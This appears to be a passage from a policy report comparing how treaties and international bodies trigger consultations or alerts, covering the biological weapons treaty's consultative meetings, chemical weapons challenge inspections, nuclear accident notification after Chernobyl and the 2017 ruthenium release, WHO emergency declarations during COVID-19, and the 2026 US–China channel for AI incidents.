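The parties added the practical details at later conferences. Under the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document*, adopted in 1991, a state sends its request for a consultative meeting to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are the treaty's depositaries and look after its official texts. They may not refuse the request. They must inform all parties immediately, hold an informal meeting on the arrangements within 30 days and open the formal meeting within 60. Any party can therefore get a meeting on its own, but the meeting can reach a conclusion only by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block a conclusion.

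#### Cuba's complaint about an insect

The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (December 1996) noted that no state had yet used these procedures and that the parties had agreed to give a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach. Less than three weeks after the conference ended, Cuba asked the United States for an explanation.

Cuba had discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and linked it to an American aircraft used for spraying drug crops. The aircraft had crossed the island with permission on 21 October, flying from Florida to Grand Cayman, and had released what looked like a cloud of smoke. The United States took more than five weeks to reply. Cuba found the explanation unsatisfactory and took the matter to several UN bodies, while the State Department dismissed the allegation as "deliberate disinformation".

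On 30 June 1997 Cuba invoked Article V and asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene a meeting. The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, within the 60-day limit but ten months after the flight. Cuba and the United States argued their cases on the first day, and other participants doubted that they could reach a conclusion at the meeting. They gave all parties another month to submit observations, and twelve states did so.

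The British chairman reported in December that no definitive conclusion was possible, partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. Cuba had asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, saying it had already provided the facts. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to trace the origin of the insects. Neither government pursued the matter further.

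Cuba's right to call a meeting did not come with a ten-day deadline for answers or a team of entomologists, which together might have settled the question while the evidence was fresh.

#### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

The only other consultative meeting took place 25 years later. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded work there for years under a programme to secure weapons materials and employ weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union. Many of the documents Russia presented as secret had long been available online, including on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv.

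Russia held press conferences and raised the matter repeatedly at the UN Security Council before it put any questions to the United States under the convention. It sent its questions on 13 June and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied by the deadline that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this and requested a consultative meeting on 29 June.

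The procedure then worked as the parties had designed it. According to UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office, the informal meeting was on 27 July and the formal one opened on 26 August, both within the time limits. The three depositaries that convened the formal meeting included the accuser and one of the accused. Aidan Liddle, the British ambassador who had chaired the preparations, rejected Russia's claims but committed his country to following the process (Liddle (2022), in *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*).

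Ukraine and the United States attended the Geneva meeting and answered in detail. They thought the complaint was propaganda, but they seem to have judged that staying away would look worse than answering it. Seven months earlier, Russia had stayed away from the meetings in Vienna about its troops on Ukraine's border, and it had also called Ukraine's complaint propaganda.

The meeting was private, and 89 parties took part. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that they reached no consensus on the outcome. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos reviews the statements that governments published and finds that only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had violated the convention. Eight states, including China, supported Russia's use of the procedure or said that questions remained, while 42 rejected the allegations. Twelve expressed support for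 the convention without taking a side, and 25 published nothing.

Russia's conduct suggests it wanted the meeting for publicity. It kept raising new issues, so the accused states could never finish answering. On the first day of the main session, other delegations discovered that Russia was already circulating a statement deploring the outcome. China, Cuba and several others signed it.

#### The vote in the Security Council

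Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets any party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. Russia was the first state to use it, on 24 October 2022. It proposed that the council's 15 members form a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. Mexico called it unrealistic to expect a report with recommendations in 28 days, and the UN's disarmament office said it had neither a mandate nor the technical capacity for such an investigation.

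When the council voted on 2 November, Russia and China were in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if nobody had a veto. Any party can complain under Article VI, but a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself, as the United States could have done here if Russia had found nine votes.

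Russia lost, but the affair still damaged the convention. At the review conference later that year, Russia blocked the final document from mentioning the consultative meeting or the Security Council's decision. As a result, the parties did not complete a formal review of how the treaty was working.

### Penalties for abusive requests

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties allow inspections and penalise unjustified requests for them. An unjustified inspection can expose a factory or a military base to outsiders, which is more serious than wasting a week of diplomats' time on an unnecessary meeting.

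Under the chemical convention, a state must not make unfounded inspection requests, and it must provide all the appropriate information on which its suspicion is based. After an inspection, the Executive Council considers whether there was a violation and, separately, whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the council examines whether that state should pay part of the cost. An inspection that finds nothing does not by itself prove abuse.

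The test-ban treaty is stricter about frivolous or abusive requests. If the council rejects a request or ends an inspection on these grounds, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, for a period it chooses. A large state would probably worry more about losing these rights than about paying.

The biological convention has no equivalent. The participants share the cost of a consultative meeting whether or not the complaint has merit, and, as Lentzos observes, nothing stops Russia from requesting more meetings. A state can also add accusations as the procedure goes along, which the OSCE's Berlin mechanism prevents by fixing the agenda. A rule that the accused need only answer questions it received in advance would have avoided much of the trouble at the 2022 meeting while still letting Russia be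 heard.

A penalty also requires somebody to decide that a request was abusive. Russia's complaint under the biological convention looks like an abuse, while Cuba may have believed its own, but the convention's meetings work by consensus and couldn't have penalised either state. A penalty is therefore more realistic in a treaty with a council that votes. In a treaty between only two states, each would presumably consider the other's requests abusive and its own justified.

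### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though states have accused each other of violating it. The United States repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantanamo Bay.

Deterrence cannot fully explain why no state has used the power, because OPCW investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. Supporters of the convention can still argue that the power deterred some governments that never came under suspicion, and this may be true. But deterrence also depends on a belief that somebody might make a request, and some officials and analysts warned years ago that the power would lose its credibility if it stayed unused.

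States may hold back from requesting an inspection because they fear one in return, perhaps of their most sensitive military laboratory. Russia's counter-questions in 2021 show that a state accused under Article IX may respond in kind, at least when this takes only a letter. The fear should be strongest among the large military powers, which have the most to hide and also the best intelligence on others. Small states have less reason to fear a return inspection, but they seldom have the satellites and spies to build a case, so their restraint is weak evidence of whether fear of retaliation deters requests.

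Another possible reason is fear of a false negative, where the inspectors find nothing although the state is guilty. The accused government could then cite their report against its critics for years. This worry is reasonable because days can pass before the inspectors enter, and they have 84 hours inside. The report must also assess how far the host cooperated, which limits the damage somewhat, but few people outside the OPCW would read that assessment.

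An accuser must also reveal some of what it knows. Its request has to name the site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second, and describe the suspected violation. Such precise details may lead the host state to look for the informant who supplied them. The accuser can withhold the location until shortly before the 12-hour notice, which protects the inspection from leaks but does little to protect an informant afterwards.

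Events in Syria help test some of these explanations. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The bombing revealed that they knew where the sites were at least as clearly as a request would have done, so the need to keep the locations secret can hardly explain why they did not request an inspection. Fear of a false negative fits better, because Syria could have emptied the buildings before admitting inspectors. The three governments may also have wanted to punish Syria, which an inspection cannot do.

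Governments could also get facts from the fact-finding mission for Syria that the OPCW's director-general had set up, so no state had to act as the accuser. The mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). Governments have less need of a confrontational power of their own if an international official can start an inquiry, which probably explains part of the restraint over Syria. It does not explain the case of Iran, where the suspicion concerned a hidden programme and there was no attack to investigate.

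No single explanation covers all the cases. Fear of retaliation seems the most plausible explanation in disputes between major powers. When the suspected state is weaker and has time to remove evidence, the most plausible explanation seems to be fear that an inspection would wrongly clear it. Both explanations are inferred from what governments did, because governments seldom publish their reasons for not making a request.

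Better evidence would have to come from inside those governments. If the accusers' records show that defence ministries objected because of their own laboratories, that would suggest a fear of retaliation. Objections from intelligence agencies would suggest a wish to protect sources, and pessimistic advice from weapons inspectors would suggest a fear of a false negative. Practice inspections could test whether the fear of a false negative is justified. Under the convention's time limits, a host could hide evidence at a real plant and the organisers could count how often the inspectors found it.

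Finding out whether the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations requires records from the governments it was meant to deter. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, investigators have had a better chance of reading the files of the Syrian government, which broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the files show that officials moved or cancelled work because they expected a challenge inspection, the power to request one had some effect without any state using it. If challenge inspections never appear in the files, that would suggest officials had stopped taking the threat seriously.

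## Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks: the state of origin, the affected state or an international official

Governments have hidden reactor explosions and epidemics for days or longer because the news embarrasses officials, frightens the public and damages trade. They have done this even though an unplanned event might seem easier to admit to than a secret weapons programme.

Two global agreements try to get states to report accidents and outbreaks sooner. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the state of origin has to report first, and other states can do little until it does. The International Health Regulations also require the state of origin to report, but they let the World Health Organization (WHO) question that state based on reports from other sources. They also create a third-party trigger by letting WHO's director-general declare an emergency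 over that state's objection.

### The silence after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Contaminated air reached Sweden on Sunday, but nobody there raised the alarm until Monday morning, when workers set off radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated all non-essential staff.

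Sweden worked out roughly what had happened in about three hours. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that the institute heard of the alarm at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency group half an hour later. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive substances in its latest Stockholm sample showed that a reactor had failed, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the defence scientists had listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

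A Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear energy and electric power, and all three said they had no explanation, Schmemann reported in the *New York Times* article *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. The Swedish embassy asked again in the afternoon and got another denial, according to an account in Kyiv Post. Persson, a Swede who helped trace the cloud, recalled fearing that he was wrong and had caused a serious political crisis.

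Soviet television broadcast a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m., about 68 hours after the explosion. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor, measures were being taken, those affected were receiving aid and the government had set up a commission. It did not give figures for the release or forecast where the cloud would go. The White House said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels either (UPI, 1986).

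Swedish officials needed those details to decide, for example, whether cows could graze outdoors. The radiation institute later wrote that it lacked the information and time to weigh costs and benefits formally, so it relied on common sense and rules of thumb.

Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained that whoever was responsible had ignored international agreements on warning other countries. The state responsible had indeed given no warning, but there was little binding law requiring one. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents.

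### What the state of origin must report

States adopted the early notification convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The IAEA's record of the negotiations mentions several competing proposals for which accidents to cover. The final text, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", along with fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of nuclear material and some uses of radioactive substances. It does not list nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows but does not require states to report other accidents, and the five recognised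 nuclear powers said they intended to do so.

After an accident that meets the threshold, Article 2 requires the state of origin to notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected "forthwith", giving the time, the nature of the accident and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must then promptly send any data it has that would help those countries limit the harm. Under Article 5, this includes the cause, the quantity, composition and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures taken. The state must update this information as the emergency develops. Every party must also have a contact point available around the clock.

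Article 2 would have required the Soviet Union to give Sweden most of the information it wanted on 28 April. But the article sets no deadline in hours, and the state has to provide only the data it has at the time.

The threshold is a bigger problem because the convention neither defines it with a number nor says who decides whether an accident meets it. An accident counts if it has sent radioactive material across a border, or may do so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state of origin normally has the facts first, so in practice it judges whether it must warn anyone. Words such as "may" and "could" favour an early warning, since the state does not need to be sure of harm abroad. An affected state could also cite the Lake Lanoux award, in which the tribunal refused to let France alone decide whether its works might hurt Spain, but by then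 the radiation would have arrived.

### When the affected state can ask for consultations

Article 6 lets an affected state, acting alone, request more information or consultations to reduce the radiological harm on its territory. The state of origin must respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable".

But this duty falls only on a state that is "providing information" under Article 2. A government that reports an accident and then gives vague answers must respond to its neighbours' questions, but on a literal reading, one that denies the accident altogether owes them nothing under Article 6. If the convention had been in force, Sweden's position would have been stronger at 9 p.m. on 28 April, after the Soviet announcement, than at noon, when it needed help more.

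An affected state could reply that a government should not escape one duty by breaching another. This seems the better reading if the parties must apply the treaty in good faith, but somebody would have to rule on it. Under Article 11, states that disagree about how to apply the convention must consult each other, and after a year either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of this last step when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Soviet Union appears to have opted out too, and its opt-out would also cover Russia.

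Article 11 therefore lets a suspicious state demand talks even if the state of origin admits nothing. The talks would be about a legal dispute, though, and a state that had opted out could let them drag on without much risk.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

A cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, tested the convention in 2017. Air monitors do not normally detect this metal. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan told colleagues in an informal European network that it had found some, and reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day.

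Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues compiled more than 1,100 air measurements from Europe and beyond in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). The highest European reading, 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, came from Romania and was harmless. The researchers estimated the total release at about 250 terabecquerels, a very large amount for a single accident, and nobody had declared one.

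Their case for an origin in the southern Urals works largely by elimination:

- A damaged reactor would have emitted many radioactive substances, but the filters contained almost nothing unusual except ruthenium.
- A satellite burning up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude. Mountain stations found less than nearby stations in the valleys, and no space agency reported a missing satellite.
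- Romania had the highest readings, but the cloud reached many of its stations at once, so it must have travelled far enough to become several hundred kilometres wide.

Air that reached the Romanian town of Zimnicea on 30 September had passed four or five days earlier near Mayak, a large complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Traces of a shorter-lived form of ruthenium showed that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years before, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. Masson and colleagues hypothesize that Mayak may have needed fresh fuel to make a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

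Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined stable ruthenium isotopes caught in air filters and found them consistent with civilian nuclear activity. This makes a secret weapons project a less likely explanation for the release.

### Russia's denial and the limits of outside evidence

Regional authorities in the Urals ruled out any local release on 9 October. On 21 November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak immediately denied being the source.

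The Mayak Production Association said that it had not separated ruthenium-106 from spent fuel for many years, and that an accident during reprocessing would have released dozens of other substances. It also pointed out that very high readings came from Romania and Slovakia, some 3,000 kilometres away. An adviser to its director later said that the plant did routinely process the isotope, but that its emissions were so small that "we can only see it in the chimney", according to an AP report in Courthouse News. In December a commission set up by Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, cleared the plant, Michigan Public (2017) reported. Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium had come from a satellite instead.

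Mayak's best argument is the one about the missing substances, but Masson and colleagues answer that ruthenium can turn into a gas during reprocessing and separate from the rest, so an accident at a late stage could release it almost alone. The evidence from the ground is weaker. Some of the highest deposits were within 20 kilometres of Mayak, but people also look harder for contamination near a nuclear plant. A French campaign group took soil from eight places around the complex, all at least 16 kilometres away, and only one sample contained the isotope. Measurements at the plant could have settled much of the dispute.

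Russia's Nuclear Safety Institute invited foreign experts to join an inquiry into the 2017 release of ruthenium-106, which met in January and April 2018 but reached no joint conclusion. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and got no positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. The group still considers an origin between the Volga and the Urals most plausible, but cannot name the exact place.

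The convention did little to help these governments. No state appears to have invoked Article 6, and Russia could have replied that it was not providing information because it had no accident to report. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have said that such low levels had no safety significance abroad. That defence has some merit for the cloud that reached Europe, but it is weaker for the first hours after a release of this size, when nobody could have been sure where the wind would take it or how much would fall in rain.

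The IAEA did not have much power either. On 7 October it asked 43 states for their measurements and whether they knew of a source. All of them sent data, but none admitted to an accident. Under the convention, the agency must pass on what the state of origin reports, but it has no right to demand an explanation from the state it suspects.

The affected states also had little reason to push harder, because nobody was hurt. They would have applied much more diplomatic pressure if the cloud had been dangerous. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a government can deny an accident indefinitely under these rules, but weaker evidence that it could do so after serious harm.

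### How the health regulations start the process

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease that China was slow to disclose. The regulations bind nearly every country and give WHO some of the powers that the IAEA lacked in 2017.

The process runs as follows:

1. Health officials assess a worrying event in their country, within 48 hours if reports of it are urgent.
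2. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
3. WHO can also use other sources, such as news reports, doctors or foreign governments. Other states should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller.
4. WHO asks the state of origin to verify such a report. That state must reply within 24 hours with the public health information it has.
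5. WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the state refuses and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.
6. The director-general decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal name for an international health alert.

The standard for notifying WHO of a disease outbreak is much more concrete than the nuclear convention's. A government asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread across borders and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify WHO. It must always report some diseases, including SARS and smallpox. The government still answers the questions itself, but a dishonest answer is easier to spot. Drafters of AI escalation criteria could use the same method.

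The verification request in step 4 is a clarification request made by an official. A foreign government can pass its suspicion to WHO instead of making the accusation itself. WHO can also keep a source confidential where this is duly justified, which protects people such as a doctor who talks without permission. But before WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must consult the state concerned and try to get the report verified.

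### Declaring an emergency over a state's objection

The director-general must consult the state of origin before declaring an emergency. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general seeks the views of an emergency committee of outside experts and then decides. The state can present its case to the committee, which should include at least one expert nominated by the state, but the state cannot veto the decision.

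The committee has no veto either. In July 2022 a majority of its members opposed calling the spread of mpox an international emergency, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

States probably accept this much discretion because a declaration has few legal consequences. The director-general then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the definition of these recommendations as "non-binding advice". The declaration alerts every government and damages the state of origin's economy if others close their borders, but it does not require anyone to do anything. WHO inspectors also cannot enter a country without its consent.

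Like NATO's Article 4, the regulations separate the power to raise an alarm from the power to act on it. But under the regulations, a single official can raise the alarm about a state against that state's wishes.

### Where the delay arose in January 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic strained each of these steps. In December 2019, doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent internal notices, which soon leaked. The next day it published a statement about 27 cases on its website. WHO had received no notification from China when its office there found the statement and its headquarters picked up a report from ProMED, an online service that tracks outbreaks.

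WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and repeated the request the next day. China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases. The regulations allow 24 hours for a reply, so China's was only about a day late.

The bigger delay came afterwards. Chinese laboratories had decoded most or all of the virus's genome by about 3 January, but the sequence became public only on the 11th. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on the 13th. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until the 20th, though doctors in Wuhan had already seen signs of it. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings that month in which WHO officials, who were publicly praising China's openness, complained that it was not sharing enough data.

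A state can answer a verification request on time and still leave out the most important information. WHO could ask China again but could not compel an answer. It also had reason to stay polite because its staff needed Chinese permission to visit Wuhan, and they first went there on 20 and 21 January.

WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and disagreed over whether to declare an emergency. Some members thought it was too early because there were only a handful of cases outside China. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency without the committee's agreement, but he waited. He flew to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, called the committee back and declared an emergency on 30 January. By then WHO knew of nearly 100 cases in 18 countries outside China.

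The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events at the request of WHO's members. In May 2021 the panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, on 22 January. It also thought that health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully that month, and that the regulations tended to hold WHO back when it needed to move fast.

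The panel was at least as critical of what other governments did next. It called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see how the virus would spread instead of preparing for it. A declaration on 22 January might therefore have changed less than its supporters hope, since governments that ignored the alarm on 30 January might well have ignored it then too.

WHO's power to ask questions seems to have worked better here than its power to declare emergencies. WHO sent its first request within a day of finding a public statement and did not have to wait for another state to complain. The director-general could declare an emergency without China's consent, but he relied on China for facts and access, which seems to have made him cautious.

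### The amendments of 2024 and the American rejection

The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The United States started the talks on changing the regulations in January 2022 with a long list of proposals, some of which would have made it easier for WHO to act on unofficial reports.

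States agreed on something much milder in June 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, and their main points are these:

- The director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs a coordinated response.
- Each government must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations.
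- A new committee of states will help governments carry out the regulations, but it cannot enforce them.
- WHO has more duties to help poorer countries get vaccines and medicines.

States gave the WHO director-general a stronger alert but no better way of finding out when to issue it. They turned down an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. They also left Article 9, on unofficial reports, unchanged, so WHO must still try to verify such a report with the state of origin before acting on it.

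The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, and ten other states also rejected them. Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first. The US administration objected on political grounds, saying the changes threatened American sovereignty, and the health department claimed they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

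That claim does not fit the text, which still defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding. Article 3 still recognises each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The administration's complaint that some of the new language was vague was stronger, since nobody can yet say how WHO will interpret its duty to promote "equity and solidarity".

A state that rejects amendments stays bound by the older version, so the rejection alone did not end the United States' duty to notify WHO or the director-general's power to declare an emergency there. The United States' departure from WHO in January 2026 matters more. States outside WHO can be party to the regulations, but a government that left WHO partly over its handling of COVID-19 seems unlikely to answer the organisation's questions within 24 hours.

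### A trigger for the UN secretary-general

In a policy brief of March 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the General Assembly for a similar standing authority to convene an "emergency platform" after a "complex global shock", meaning an event that harms many countries and several parts of the economy or society at once. He listed climate disasters, pandemics, biological accidents or attacks, breakdowns in trade or finance, large-scale disruption in cyberspace, major events in outer space and unforeseen dangers.

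Under Guterres's proposal, the secretary-general would decide when to convene the platform, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and the governments concerned. The platform would bring together states, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited period and ask them for commitments, but it could not order a state to do anything.

Some governments still worried that the platform would duplicate existing UN bodies or let the secretary-general interfere in their internal affairs. The broad definition of a "complex global shock" gave them reason to worry, because it would have left the secretary-general largely free to decide what counted as one. Decisions about health emergencies, by contrast, involve a committee of specialists and a list of criteria.

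World leaders left the platform out of the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, and did not give the secretary-general standing power to start the process. In Action 54 of the pact, they recognised his role in convening states during crises and asked him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states.

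States may have objected partly to the platform's breadth or cost, so its failure does not prove that they reject every trigger an official can use. They already accept one about as broad in Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets the secretary-general bring to the Security Council any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace. The council's rules then require a meeting. Like NATO's Article 4, the clause is self-judging, but an official makes the judgement instead of a state.

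Secretaries-general have seldom invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter. António Guterres first did so on 6 December 2023, almost seven years into the job, over the war in Gaza. The Security Council met on 8 December, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire. The permanent members probably accept Article 99 because each can veto any resolution proposed at a resulting meeting.

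## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an arrangement between two governments, like the American agreements of 1971 and 1998, but more limited than either. It gives no role to an international official. According to the public statements, one government will be able to warn the other about a serious incident, but the statements do not oblige the other to answer, hold talks or hand over information. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have said that the channel was working.

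### How the channel came about

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. More than two years passed without another official meeting. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI systems.

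Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Expectations were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought a first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

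US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the talks did not cover US chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

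According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the AI session as the first under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore also in charge of AI safety.

The two governments published separate accounts of the result after Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Neither document is a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published a few hours before the fact sheet, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement,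 and this remained true afterwards.

### The American and Chinese texts

The lines on AI are short enough to compare in full. The American wording comes from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprinted the fact sheet.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it says both leaders agreed to use | AI |
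| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | The two sides agree to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two sides agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
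| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Duty to warn, answer, consult or disclose | None | None |

The difference in names could affect the channel's scope. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to such systems would exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong with AI so far. The White House evidently uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments may have the same incidents in mind. But without a definition, which would take only one line, a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could claim that the system involved was not superintelligent.

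The two texts also differ on the timing of the next exchange, but this matters less. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting in December would satisfy neither. Both texts state that the exchange "will occur", which sounds more like a forecast than an obligation.

The Chinese text also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum might help with an incident involving military AI, though the text doesn't connect it to AI.

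### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The channel was apparently still a plan, since Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build it with China.

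Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed, on military AI, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's vaguer account referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

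Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but the reported results include nothing new about the incident channel. Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the channel there, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

The next session was supposed to take place on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). The newspaper reported that both sides had confirmed the date and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. As late as 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

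Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place, and there is no public record of anything settled there. In early December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

The two governments may have met in private, but a postponement seems more likely. China's Commerce Ministry announced the first AI session within days. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the 23–24 November farm trade talks in Beijing the day after they ended. The date for the AI meeting was also awkward for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving. United Daily News says the September talks set a looser deadline of the last quarter of the year, so the two sides could meet in December and still claim to be on schedule. Trump and Xi are due to meet that month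 at a G20 summit in Florida.

### A right to warn

Bessent's speech comes closest to describing a trigger. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said the channel should ensure that either side can promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. This amounts to a unilateral right to notify, which the receiving government could block only by leaving the line unstaffed. The sender would presumably judge for itself whether an incident was serious, since nobody else has been given that job.

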